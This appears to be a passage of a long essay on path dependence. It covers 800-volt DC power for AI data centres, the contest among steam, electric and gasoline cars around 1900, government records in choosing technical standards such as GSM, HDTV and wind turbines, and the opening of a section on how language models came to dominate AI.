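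The argument for replacing AC in the rest of the building is that DC needs less copper and fewer conversions. Patrizio (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and Nvidia back 800V DC standard for AI data centers*, reports savings of 50 to 80 percent in copper and 8 to 12 percent in annual energy costs. The lower copper figure is plausible because, for equal losses, two wires carrying DC at 800 volts need about half as much copper as three carrying AC at 480 volts. The higher figure must depend on other design changes. Patrizio also notes that Amazon, one of the largest owners of data centres, is not in the group.

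This change has its own version of the rotary converter. Huntington and Tu, in *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 Nvidia white paper, describe a "power rack" that takes AC from a building's existing supply and delivers up to about 660 kilowatts of DC to the computers next to it. Production was due to begin in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* says that owners need not change the building's electrical system, so they keep the value of what they have already built. It also reports that more than 80 companies are making equipment to the new specifications, and that a larger unit, for up to 2 megawatts per row of racks, is expected in 2027.

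Nvidia has a strong reason to make conversion cheap, because most of its customers' buildings use AC. Its publications are inconsistent about whether DC will eventually replace AC. Huntington and Tu write that DC is meant to coexist with AC, which remains the default, but elsewhere Nvidia describes a path to an "all 800 VDC future".

Commercial use has only just started. In November 2026 the Chinese company Envision announced what it called the world's first commercial deployment of an integrated 800-volt DC system, at a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Tom's Hardware's *China deploys 'world's first' 800-volt DC power system* reports that Envision plans to expand the site to 3 gigawatts. A few years of data on running costs from such sites would be better evidence than current estimates of savings.

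### Why homes still get alternating current

AC's long dominance was probably not a mistake in any of Liebowitz and Margolis's three senses. AC was the better choice for transmission until valves improved, and engineers then began using DC again where it offered a large advantage. This counts against the idea that a technology cannot return after losing to a rival, although DC never disappeared completely. Trams, underground railways and electrochemical factories still used it, which kept engineers working on converters.

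Converters let DC return in one part of the system without everyone having to switch. A long power line needs them only at its two ends, and customers do not notice the difference. Nineteenth-century railways had no equally convenient way to connect lines of different gauges. The commissioners of 1846 considered sliding axles, but every waggon that crossed between gauges would have needed them.

Households have less reason than data centres to switch to DC, even though many of their devices run on it internally. *DC In The Data Center For A More Efficient Future* (List, 2026) explains that each computer's power supply converts the AC from the wall to DC. If a home used 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year in such devices and a DC supply saved a tenth of that, the owner would save $20 a year at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. But the owner would need new wiring, sockets and appliances, as well as switches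 designed for DC, which is harder to interrupt because its current never falls to zero, as AC does twice in each cycle. A house with solar panels and a battery might save more, but its owner would still have a limited range of DC appliances to choose from. The owner of a data centre can avoid that problem by ordering the computers and the power supply together.

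## Whether steam or electric cars could have won around 1900

Electric cars, like direct current, have come back after losing to a rival. Around 1900 they competed with steam cars, which burned fuel to boil water, and gasoline (petrol) cars, which burn fuel inside the engine. Arthur and Page disagree about whether gasoline needed an early chance event to win. The evidence mostly favours Page, who thinks it did not, although electric cars had better prospects in cities than steam cars had anywhere.

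### What buyers could choose from

The numbers and average values below come from the 1900 US census, as quoted by the economic historian Foreman-Peck in *‘Technological Lock-in’ and the Power Source for the Motor Car*. The other rows also draw on Invention & Technology's *Why Internal Combustion?* and Rhodes's *Car Wars* (2014).

| | Steam | Electric | Gasoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars made | 1,681 | 1,575 | 936 |
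| Average value | $682 | $1,822 | $938 |
| Starting | Up to 20 minutes to raise steam | Immediate | Hand crank |
| Range | Limited by water | 16 miles at first, later 40–60 | Limited by fuel |
| Refuelling | Minutes, with frequent stops for water | Many hours | Minutes |
| Upkeep | Constant attention to the boiler | New batteries at least every other year | Temperamental ignition and carburettor |

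Steam cars were cheap partly because they needed no gearbox. The best-selling make, the Locomobile, cost $600. It ran quietly and climbed hills well, but took about ten minutes to start, according to *Coda* (2024), a history of the steam car's decline. Early steam cars also let their used steam escape, so they needed frequent refills of water. Sports Illustrated's *Did the crash of a Stanley Steamer in 1907 influence US foreign* (1975) describes owners carrying a hose to take water from horse troughs every 40 or 50 miles.

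Electric cars were clean and easy to drive, and had enough range for most journeys of the time. In 1908 a woman in a Studebaker electric challenged the owner of a powerful gasoline car to a ten-mile race through Philadelphia with 25 stops, like a round of shopping and visits. She won by ten minutes, because her rival had to crank the engine after every stop. The crank could also kick back and break the driver's arm.

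The census makes electric cars look more popular with private buyers than they were. Kirsch and Mom (2002), in *Visions of Transportation*, point out that it included taxis and that one company had about 850 electric cabs. Without those cabs, gasoline cars were already ahead of electric cars.

Gasoline cars had overtaken both rivals by 1902, when *Motor World* reported that they "undoubtedly" led in output. According to *Automobile Industry*, a newspaper report on the next census of car makers, about 18,700 of the roughly 21,700 cars made in 1904 were gasoline (86 percent) and 1,425 were electric, which leaves nearly 1,600 for steam. (Foreman-Peck writes that all but 300 were gasoline cars, but the census counted more electric cars than that.) Production of steam and electric cars had barely changed since 1900, while that of gasoline cars had grown twentyfold.

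### Races, horse troughs and the Stanley brothers

Arthur and Cowan cite several chance events that may have helped gasoline, including races that its rivals lost. In 1894, a steam tractor built for the Comte de Dion finished first in a French race, but the judges disqualified it as impractical because it needed a stoker as well as a driver. De Dion then gave up steam. The need for a stoker was a real drawback, however, and steam vehicles made up only two of about 90 finishers in the seven French races from 1895 to 1900 that Foreman-Peck lists. One was the fastest in its race and the other the slowest. Over that many races, steam's poor record seems to reflect the engines more than bad luck. Electric cars had some success at races, and one won an award for its safety, quietness and ease of control at America's first car race, in Chicago in 1895.

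The best-known chance event is an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 1914, which closed the public horse troughs where steam cars took on water. It came far too late to decide the contest, since about 99 percent of the 568,000 cars made in the United States that year had internal combustion engines, according to Gizmodo's *About 40% of American-Made Cars in 1900 Were Steam Powered*.

Steam cars did not need troughs, because a condenser could turn the used steam back into water. In an American trial in 1902, most steam cars used between 80 and 115 gallons of water per 100 miles. White's cars used only 6 to 10, which suggests that they already had condensers. The closure of the troughs may have hurt the few remaining owners of older steam cars, but it cannot explain why so few remained.

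Some people also blame steam's defeat on the Stanley brothers, the best-known makers of steam cars, who refused to adopt mass production. They built only 730 cars in 1917. The historian Charles McLaughlin claimed that steam would have won if Henry Ford had chosen it. But the Stanleys were two of many manufacturers, and *Coda* notes that Locomobile sold about 5,000 steam cars between 1899 and 1902. Locomobile's owner then switched to gasoline while steam sales were at their height.

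Locomobile's history also fits awkwardly with Arthur's model, in which a variant that gets far enough ahead keeps winning. Foreman-Peck observes that Locomobile made more cars than any gasoline manufacturer of the time, yet this did not lock in steam. The number of new American steam car makers rose from 8 in 1898 to 34 in 1901, then fell to 6 in 1904. Either the early lead was too small to matter or increasing returns were still weak.

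### Why gasoline won so early

Two popular explanations for gasoline's success, the Model T and the electric starter, came too late, like the horse troughs, to explain its 86 percent share in 1904. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, and Cadillac fitted the first effective electric starter in 1912. Both do help to explain why electric cars later lost the city drivers they had kept. By 1913 the average electric car cost $2,800, while a Model T cost little more than $600. The starter made gasoline cars easy to start, which had been one of the electric car's main attractions. The historian Mom (1997) argues that the modern gasoline car is itself an "electrified" car.

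Cheap oil does not explain steam's defeat well, because steam cars also burned gasoline or kerosene, and used more of it. In the 1902 trial they averaged 11.9 gallons per 100 miles, compared with 6.2 for gasoline cars. At a typical American price of 12 cents a gallon, the extra fuel cost about 69 cents per 100 miles. But the average steam car was $256 cheaper, so an owner would have had to drive about 37,000 miles before the extra fuel used up that saving. Fuel cost roughly twice as much in Europe, which halves the distance. Fuel prices therefore help to explain why Europeans bought so few steam cars, but few American owners could have driven far enough by 1902 for fuel costs to put them off.

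A better explanation is that gasoline cars were improving faster and suited longer journeys. The average speed of finishers in long French road races rose from 14.3 miles an hour in 1896 to 26.5 in 1899. Steam led in America partly because manufacturers there had started later than the French and were still learning to build good gasoline engines in 1900, whereas the steam engine was simpler and more familiar. *Coda* finds that steam cars improved relatively little from year to year, and that drivers always had to wait for them to start.

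Early buyers were mostly wealthy men who wanted to tour the countryside. Shops across the country already sold gasoline and kerosene, but small towns and rural areas had almost no electricity. Heavy batteries also made electric cars a poor choice for bad country roads. Rhodes explains that most families could afford at most one car, so manufacturers looked for a single type that could do everything. An electric car that was better for most journeys could therefore still lose buyers if it was unsuited to the rest.

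Foreman-Peck's main evidence that gasoline didn't win by accident is that it won in four countries. Of the makers that entered the industry between 1895 and 1904, 68 percent chose gasoline in the United States, 85 percent in Germany, 88 percent in Britain and 91 percent in France. He calculates that if steam had had an even chance in each market, it would have lost all four only about 6 percent of the time. The calculation assumes the markets were independent, but French companies used German engine designs and American engineers copied French cars. Still, French roads, fuel prices and laws were very different from American ones, and steam never came close to winning in France, so it is hard to see which small event could have made steam the world's standard.

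### Electric taxis as an alternative

The case for electric cars is stronger, partly because people did not have to own them. The Electric Vehicle Company and its affiliates, which operated from 1897 to 1912, planned to put fleets of electric taxis in large American cities. A fleet owner could avoid several problems that private buyers faced. According to National Geographic's *The forgotten history of New York’s first electric taxi fleet*, staff changed the cabs' batteries at a former ice rink on Broadway. The short range mattered little because they did this whenever a cab returned. As a result, an engineer reported in 1899, cabs averaged only seven miles on each charge.

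The company defaulted in 1907, and many historians have concluded that it chose the wrong technology. Kirsch and Mom argue instead that two ideas of transport were competing, one in which people bought journeys and another in which they bought cars. Kirsch's *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History* presents the alternative as a mixed system, with electric and gasoline vehicles providing different services. Rhodes reports Kirsch's view that the company's failure harmed the reputation of electric vehicles for years.

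Some of the fleet's problems came from bad timing. It expanded before a more durable battery arrived in 1902, and its early tyres lasted only 200 or 300 miles. But similar ventures in London and Paris also failed, so the American company's management cannot fully explain its failure. The New York operator decided to give up its electric cabs in 1912. By then, its manager considered gasoline cabs safer because the heavy electric ones skidded on their solid tyres.

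Many urban delivery companies used electric trucks into the 1920s, which makes Kirsch's mixed system believable. A better-run taxi company might have kept electric vehicles common in cities for longer, but people would still have bought gasoline cars to travel between cities.

### What an earlier electricity grid might have changed

In *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, published in *Nature Energy*, Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) tried to measure how much electricity supply mattered. They combined records of more than 36,000 American car models made between 1895 and 1942 with data on local roads, gasoline and electricity, then built a statistical model of how manufacturers chose which type to make (Anthropocene's *Q*, 2021). They found that electric cars cost about the same as gasoline cars after adjusting for performance and other features. Electric car makers tended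 to be in counties where electricity had arrived early and was expanding fast.

Taalbi and Nielsen then used the model to estimate what manufacturers would have done if the electricity supply of 1917 or 1922 had existed in 1902. *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021) reports that electric cars might have reached 68 to 79 percent of the market if the grid had been 20 years ahead. In Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, Taalbi and Nielsen consider a dual system most plausible, with electric cars in the cities and gasoline cars stronger in the countryside.

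Better electricity supply would plausibly have helped electric cars. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022) studied 422 Norwegian municipalities between 2010 and 2017 and found results consistent with early charging stations increasing electric car sales.

The figure of 68 to 79 percent deserves much less confidence. Places that got electricity early also differed in other ways, such as wealth and the kinds of journey people made, and a statistical model can adjust only for the differences it includes. A manufacturer's local electricity supply is an imperfect guide to what its customers had at home. The simulation also takes a relationship found in a few well-supplied places and applies it to a whole country, at a level of supply no country had in 1902.

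Foreman-Peck's figures allow a rough check of Taalbi and Nielsen's argument. In 1905 Berlin used five times as much electricity per person as London. Among new car makers, 13 percent of German firms chose electric cars, compared with 6 percent of British firms. This fits the argument, but the large majority of German makers still chose gasoline. There were only 12 German electric makers, so the comparison gives little indication of the size of the effect.

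The imagined change is also too large to count as a small event. The electricity industry took 35 years from Edison's first station in 1882 to reach its 1917 level, and the simulation assumes it could have done so in 20. Private power companies had little reason to move that fast, because supplying households was often unprofitable. Even if the estimate is right, the electric car lost because nobody made a large investment, not because of bad luck.

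### How electric cars came back

Electric cars remained marginal for most of the twentieth century mainly because batteries stored so little energy. Invention & Technology gives typical figures of 10 watt-hours per pound for a battery and 6,000 for gasoline. Even if an engine wastes four-fifths of the gasoline's energy, a pound of gasoline provides 120 times as much usable energy as a pound of battery. With so few electric cars on the road, their manufacturers could not pay for much battery research.

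Government pressure alone was not enough to revive electric cars. In 1990 California adopted a rule requiring large carmakers to sell zero-emission cars from 1998, but later weakened it. General Motors began leasing an electric car, the EV1, in 1996. In the early 2000s carmakers recalled several thousand leased electric cars and disposed of almost all of them, although many drivers loved them (Eisler 2023, *Computers on Wheels*).

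Other products made the battery problem easier. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for camcorders, and makers of phones and laptops then bought them in huge numbers. Tesla's first car, in 2008, ran on thousands of small cells like those in laptops. Electric cars thus benefited from learning by doing that electronics buyers had paid for, which in effect covered much of the subsidy that a slow starter like Arthur's variant B needs.

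Resources' *What Does an Electric Vehicle Replace?* reports that electric cars still made up less than 1 percent of the American market until 2018. Growth since then has been much faster worldwide. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that one in four new cars sold in 2025 was electric, more than 20 million in all. In July, IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) raised the forecast for 2026 to 29 percent of world sales, and to more than 60 percent in China. These figures include plug-in hybrids, which also have a gasoline engine (Venter, *Nearly 30% of all new cars sold this year to be electric*, 2026). Only about 5 percent of all cars in use are electric, because most older cars are still on the road.

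Policy still affects sales. 金融界's *10月全球新能源汽车销量209万辆重回增长，中国出口创单月纪录* (2026) reports that European sales in October were 36 percent higher than a year earlier. An analyst attributed the rise to purchase grants, fuel prices, emission rules and a wider choice of models, and said that the American market, which lost its federal tax credit in 2025, had only stabilised at a low level.

### Which parts could have gone differently

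Steam's defeat probably did not depend on any small event. Its brief success in America depended on cheap fuel and unreliable gasoline engines, and by 1902 those engines were already becoming more reliable. Gasoline's success outside cities was also likely, because no battery of the time could compete over long distances.

Electric cars' share of the city market could more easily have turned out differently. It depended on electricity supply, on when durable batteries arrived and on whether fleet companies survived their first few years. The date of the electric car's return could also have been different, because it depended on batteries that companies had developed for other purposes. Without camcorders and laptops, carmakers or governments would have had to pay for much more of that development, and electric cars might have returned decades later.

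The success of electric cars today does not show that people chose wrongly in 1900, when lithium-ion batteries did not exist. A stronger complaint is that gasoline cars harmed people who had no say in buying them. An engineer objected to their foul exhaust as early as 1896, but a cleaner engine would mostly have benefited people other than the buyer, so manufacturers had little reason to develop one. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that somebody can profit from correcting a costly mistake therefore does not work well here. Taalbi and Nielsen estimate that with an earlier electricity grid, carbon dioxide emissions per mile from personal transport could have been up to 75 percent lower in 1940. That figure depends on the same uncertain simulation, and hardly anyone in 1900 could have known that the emissions would matter.

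## How well governments have chosen among rival variants

Electric cars might have kept more of the city market after 1900 if governments had paid to build the electricity grid earlier. But officials would have had to commit the money before anyone knew how good electric or gasoline cars would become. In the 1980s David used three terms to describe this kind of dilemma. The "narrow window" is the short time in which a small push can decide which variant wins. The "blind giants" are governments, which have the most power over the outcome when they know the least about the variants. The "angry orphans" are people who bought the variant that lost.

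Economists have drawn opposite conclusions from this about when to choose. Some recommend choosing early, while few people own equipment they would have to replace, so that everyone benefits from a common network sooner. David would wait until people know more. He accepts that waiting hurts present users, so the right time to choose depends on how fast new information is arriving.

*Standards battles and public policy* (Cabral and Kretschmer) adds a government to Arthur's model. More buyers naturally prefer the better variant, but officials don't know which one is better and can only watch what people adopt. An official who cares only about present users should support the leader at once, because that adds each new buyer to the larger network. An official who cares only about future users should wait until the leader has almost won, then pay for enough adoptions of the other variant to halve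 the lead. If the leader is better, it will probably win anyway, so this subsidy matters mainly when the lead was an accident.

The table applies their method to a market in which 52 percent of buyers prefer the better variant and a lead of 21 decides the contest:

| Policy | Average adoptions until one variant has won | Chance that the worse one wins |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one at random at the start | 0 | 50% |
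| Pick whichever first leads by 5 | 25 | 40% |
| Leave it to buyers | 360 | 16% |
| Wait for a lead of 20, then add 10 adoptions of the other | 590 | 11% |

Patience reduces the error but keeps the market divided for much longer. Cabral and Kretschmer conclude that officials who care about both present and future users may do best not to intervene. Their model omits the possibility that a new, better variant will appear during the wait.

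A government's delay in choosing can even cause a technology to fail. In 1982 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, declined to choose among five systems for stereo sound on AM radio. Greenstein (1994) explains in *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors* that buyers in such markets often "sit on the fence" until others have committed. The FCC chose a system in 1993, after most music listeners had moved to FM.

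### One mobile standard or several

In the 1980s European countries ran several incompatible analogue mobile networks, so a phone from one country often didn't work in the next. Engineers compared eight experimental digital systems in Paris in 1986. The following year, operators from 13 countries agreed to build networks to a single standard, GSM, and a European directive reserved radio frequencies for it. The first GSM network opened in Finland in 1991.

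The United States had a single analogue standard, but for digital phones the FCC let each operator choose its own. Some chose GSM and others chose CDMA, in which many calls share the same frequencies and each phone uses a code to pick out its own call.

Cabral and Kretschmer report that mobile phones at first spread faster in Europe than in the United States, at roughly comparable prices, and worked better away from their home network. At the end of 2000, Britain had about 74 mobile subscriptions for every 100 people, and the United States had about 39. Europe's single standard explains only part of this gap, because Americans usually had to pay to receive mobile calls and had cheap landlines. The two markets later became much more alike.

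The American approach produced CDMA, which Europe later needed because all the main third-generation standards used it. CDMA might have had little chance to prove itself if every large country had required GSM. One reason, given by Cabral and Salant (2007) in *Evolving Technologies and Standardization*, is that companies have less incentive to improve a design when their rivals share the benefit. But free competition was not solely responsible for CDMA's success, since South Korea's government made it the national standard while it was still largely unproven, and operators there launched it in 1996.

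Europe then tried to repeat its success by agreeing on a third-generation standard in advance. Operators paid about £22 billion for licences in Britain and €50 billion in Germany in 2000, but customers were slow to take up the new services.

### Japanese and American television

Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, began research on high-definition television in the 1960s. With support from the government and manufacturers, it developed an analogue system called Hi-Vision. Estimates of the total cost ran to around $1 billion. By the end of 1991 viewers could receive eight hours of programmes a day. The sets at first cost as much as a new car.

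In 1987 the FCC set up an advisory committee, which received 23 proposals, nearly all of them analogue. In June 1990 the American company General Instrument proposed a fully digital system, which many engineers had thought was years away. Rivals followed, and in early 1993, after laboratory tests, the committee dropped NHK's entry, the last analogue one. The remaining competitors combined their designs, the FCC adopted a standard based on the result in 1996, and broadcasts began in 1998.

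If the FCC had chosen in 1988, it would almost certainly have chosen an analogue system. Greenstein notes that many observers wanted a standard that worked with existing colour sets, even if the picture was somewhat worse. The FCC instead lent each station a second channel, so that old sets kept working while people replaced them. Because the FCC waited, Americans got high-definition television several years later, but very few of them were left with obsolete sets.

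Japan found it hard to abandon Hi-Vision, its analogue high-definition television system. When an official suggested doing so in 1994, manufacturers protested and the official backed down the next day. Hi-Vision broadcasts continued until 2007, seven years after digital high-definition broadcasts had started.

European governments also backed an analogue system, HD-MAC, and gave it up in 1993. Many of the same governments had chosen GSM, so a general skill at choosing technologies cannot explain GSM's success. The more likely reason is that GSM's planners compared working digital prototypes before committing themselves, whereas HD-MAC was largely a response to the Japanese system.

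### Small turbines and large ones

After the oil crisis of 1973, the American and German governments paid large engineering companies to design very large wind turbines. Boeing built several 2.5-megawatt turbines. Germany's Growian, a 3-megawatt machine with a rotor 100 metres across, ran for only about 420 hours between 1983 and 1987.

Denmark also paid for two fairly large prototypes, but it relied mainly on small manufacturers, some of which had made farm machinery. From 1979 the state paid 30 percent of the price of any turbine whose design a test station at Risø had approved. Early models produced 55 kilowatts or less. Matching Growian's three megawatts took about 55 of these turbines, so their makers could look for faults in many machines instead of one.

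In *Signs of Hubris* (1998), the historian Matthias Heymann puts government spending on wind research from 1975 to 1988 at about $430 million in the United States, $100 million in Germany and less than $20 million in Denmark. The Danish figure excludes purchase subsidies. Despite the smaller research budget, Danish companies came to lead the world market, while most of the large prototypes led to no commercial product.

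Danish companies also benefited from California's tax credits, which created a boom in the early 1980s. They sold thousands of turbines during the boom, and several of them failed when it ended. The Americans and Germans were right about size in the long run, since the largest offshore turbines now exceed 10 megawatts, but they made the mistake of starting with large machines instead of working up to them.

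### Minitel

In the early 1980s France's state telephone service began giving households a free terminal with a screen and keyboard, called Minitel, at first to replace the printed directory. Users could soon book train tickets, check bank accounts and exchange messages, and they paid for many services through their telephone bills. Giving the terminals away overcame the problem of the slow starter, because companies had millions of potential customers before they offered any services. Britain's Prestel, which opened in 1979 and required customers to pay for their equipment, never got much beyond 90,000 subscribers.

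Minitel still earned about €830 million in 1998, but by then the internet was overtaking it. The prime minister, Lionel Jospin, had warned in 1997 that Minitel might hold France back. In 2000 about 14 percent of people in France used the internet, compared with 27 percent in Britain and 30 percent in Germany. The gap had mostly closed by 2010, though the state kept Minitel running until 2012. If Minitel caused the gap, France got more than a decade of services that its neighbours largely lacked, but adopted the internet a few years later, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

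### What larger studies have found

Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991), in *The Technology Pork Barrel*, examined six American attempts to develop commercial technology. They judged only one, a communications satellite programme, worth its cost, and the government ended it early. A solar cell programme made progress before politicians cut it. The other four, a supersonic airliner, the space shuttle, synthetic fuel and the Clinch River breeder reactor, largely failed. Congress stopped the unfinished breeder in 1983, after it had cost more than $1.5 billion.

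Cohen and colleagues blame politics more than ignorance. A large project brings jobs to particular districts, and their representatives keep defending it after it stops making economic sense. According to a Cato Institute article on government research, managers of programmes that fund many smaller projects may avoid risk because opponents can use any single failure to attack the whole programme. Governments may therefore be slow to stop large projects and too cautious in choosing small ones. But we cannot estimate how often public programmes fail from six cases, all of them large and politically prominent.

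Recent research is more favourable. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) review studies of policies that try to change what an economy produces. They explain that older comparisons of subsidised and unsubsidised industries were unreliable because growth rates alone cannot show whether a government chose well. Subsidised industries may grow slowly because a corrupt government favoured its friends, or because a competent one helped the industries that faced the greatest obstacles.

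Newer studies look for events or comparisons that get around this problem:

- Nathan Lane (2025) studied South Korea's drive to build up heavy and chemical industries from 1973 to 1979. The targeted industries grew faster than other manufacturing and kept their lead after the policy ended.
- Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley (2025) used American rivalry with the Soviet Union to isolate the effect of research spending in the space race. It raised output and employment in related manufacturing, but by about as much as other government spending would have.
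- Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Zahur (2025) built an economic model of China's support for shipbuilding after 2006. It greatly increased China's share of the world market, but the subsidies for new shipyards were wasteful.

These results show that governments can make an industry grow, which is easier than choosing the right variant within it. Juhász and colleagues make the related point that a policy can succeed in expanding steel when the real market failure was in pharmaceuticals.

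In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied car patents from 1965 to 2005 by about 3,400 companies and individual inventors. They estimated the fuel price each one faced from prices in the countries where it had patented before. A 10 percent higher price was associated with about 10 percent more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and about 6 percent fewer on combustion engines. Companies that already held many combustion patents also tended to produce more of them, so there was path dependence within firms.

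The study covers many companies and countries, so it is stronger evidence than any one of the case histories. But patents measure inventive effort, not the number or quality of the cars that people eventually drive. Higher fuel prices also left open whether batteries, hybrids or hydrogen would win, so we can't learn from the results whether officials could have chosen among them.

### Memorable failures and invisible successes

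In 2009 the US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, which made solar panels out of glass tubes. Ordinary flat silicon panels then became much cheaper, and Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011. The department also lent $465 million to Tesla in 2010, which Tesla repaid early, in 2013. People commonly cite Solyndra as an example of government failure but usually credit Tesla's success to the company.

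Juhász and colleagues argue that any sensible set of investments will include failures, so a government should be judged on whether it can "let losers go". Solyndra still counts against the department on this test, because officials kept supporting it long after its prospects had become poor. Whether successes can pay for failures also depends on who gets the profits. A lender gets back only its money with interest, so the Tesla loan could not cover Solyndra's losses. Fundación Chile, a public-private body that set up companies itself, reportedly covered the cost of all its other ventures with four successes, the most successful of them in salmon farming.

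Authors can choose cases that show governments mostly failing or mostly succeeding. Cohen and colleagues wrote about programmes that mostly failed, while Compton and 't Hart (2019), in *Great Policy Successes*, deliberately collected achievements for which they think governments get too little credit, so neither book can establish how often governments succeed. ITIF's *Where do innovations come from* observes that people usually argue about the government's role in American innovation based on their world views.

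Even a complete list of programmes would not show what the rejected variants could have done. Nobody knows how Europe would have fared with several digital phone standards, or how well Growian's successors would have worked after another ten years of funding.

### Which instruments have the better record

Governments can influence the choice of variant in several ways, and the cases suggest that the method matters at least as much as the officials' judgement.

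| Instrument | Encouraging cases | Discouraging cases |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a winner | GSM, Minitel, CDMA in South Korea | Hi-Vision, HD-MAC, Clinch River |
| Setting a performance standard or a price | Danish turbine approval, fuel prices, sulphur limits | California's 1990 electric car rule |
| Funding or testing several variants, then stopping some | American digital television, Covid-19 vaccines | None among these cases |
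| Buying for the government's own use | Military aircraft that kept a rival in production | Possibly submarine reactors |

Naming a winner has the most uneven record. It is most defensible when users benefit greatly from compatibility and engineers have already compared working versions. Baird (2007) argues that governments should lean towards standards the market has developed, even where a critical public interest is at stake.

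A performance standard specifies a result and leaves companies to find the means. American rules on sulphur from coal-fired power stations allow a rare comparison between this approach and requiring a particular technology. A 1977 law in effect required new stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. A 1990 law instead limited total emissions and let companies trade allowances. Many switched to low-sulphur coal, and compliance cost much less than forecasters had expected, although cheaper rail freight also helped. The economist David Popp (2003) found that inventions before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run, but only later ones made them better at removing sulphur.

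Companies tend to meet a performance standard with whatever technology is nearly ready, so the standard may do little for one that is slow to develop. This is why Denmark combined its approval rules with a purchase subsidy.

The US vaccine programme of 2020 is the best example of funding several variants. The government backed six Covid-19 vaccines, two of each of three types, and paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 88 percent. The true figure would be lower, because vaccines of the same type could fail for the same reason. Regulators had announced that a vaccine should be at least 50 percent effective, and trials with tens of thousands of volunteers tested this within months. Three of the six had American authorisation by the end of February 2021, a fourth received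 it in 2022, and two never did.

Government purchases can keep a variant from disappearing or make it dominant, sometimes unintentionally. Cabral and Kretschmer describe how the US Air Force bought about 60 tanker and cargo aircraft based on the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, although observers had expected it to choose Boeing. The order prolonged the DC-10 programme. The danger is that the government's needs may differ from everyone else's, as the Navy's did when it chose a reactor for submarines.

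Among these cases, governments did best when they funded several variants and stopped the failures, but only a few tried this, and they had unusual advantages. Laboratories could compare television pictures, and trials could show within months whether a vaccine worked. Reactors can't be tested that quickly, and in the meantime their builders and political supporters have strong reasons to keep them going. The statistical evidence is strongest for prices, which can redirect invention without officials choosing a design. No study has compared all four instruments on similar technologies, so any ranking of them rests mainly on case histories.

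## Whether advanced AI had to come through language models

No government chose the form of today's most capable AI systems. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did, and they all took the language-model route, which means training a large network to predict text and then training it further to reason and act. That route involved choices at four levels:

1. to use neural networks at all
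2. to build them on a design called the transformer
3. to make text prediction the main training task
4. to use the resulting models as agents, which carry out tasks on their own

An accident could have decided one of these choices without deciding the others.

### How a language model is made

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its output depends on adjustable values called parameters, and a large network has billions of them. To make a language model, engineers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. A program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this for trillions of tokens.

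Engineers track progress with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the right token. A probability of 10 percent gives a loss of 2.3, and 20 percent gives 1.6. A lower loss usually goes with wider abilities, because predicting the next word often requires knowledge, such as some geography to finish a sentence about Finland's capital.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, on up to 6 trillion tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day would need almost 70,000 years to read that much text. Training then continued on smaller amounts of selected material, including 100 billion tokens meant to help the model handle long documents.

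At this stage a model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Chatbot developers therefore add training on human preferences, a practice that became widespread around 2022. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they will prefer, and training rewards the language model for answers that the second network scores highly.

Since 2024 developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, or training by rewarding results, for tasks that a computer can check. The model writes out its working on a mathematics problem, and if the answer is correct, training makes similar working more likely. If the model can run programs or use a web browser, the same method can train it to act as an agent.

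### Neural networks and the hardware lottery

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s most AI researchers worked on symbolic methods, in which people write down facts and rules for a program to combine. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, blames the long neglect of neural networks largely on the available tools. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

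Researchers had most of the algorithms they needed for neural networks by the end of the 1980s. But neural networks need vast numbers of multiplications that can run side by side, while ordinary processors fetched data through a single channel and worked through instructions in order. The main programming languages of AI, LISP and Prolog, were also a poor fit because they were designed for logic. Some groups built special chips for neural networks around 1990, but there was no consumer market to pay for improved versions.

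Video games eventually provided that market. Graphics chips do many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to train networks on them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO*, recalls that Nvidia's chief executive supported this work and turned the company towards it long before most people thought this was a good idea.

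This was an accident in David's sense, because gamers funded the chips' development for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. Camcorder buyers likewise funded the development of the batteries that revived electric cars.

But Google's 16,000 cores also show that graphics chips were not essential. The chips made neural networks much cheaper to train, at a time when all computing was getting cheaper. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that this trend has largely decided which AI methods succeed. Researchers often try to build human knowledge into their programs, but over 70 years the most successful approaches have been "general methods that leverage computation". Neural networks are such a method, so without video games they would probably still have succeeded, but later.

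Both sides of this argument cite the human brain. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reasons that AI as general as human intelligence will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. Hooker replies in effect that the brain is a different kind of network, which runs on about as much power as an electric shaver and seems to learn through local adjustments. That is a good reason to doubt that today's networks are the only possible kind, but not to think symbolic methods would have won if history had gone differently.

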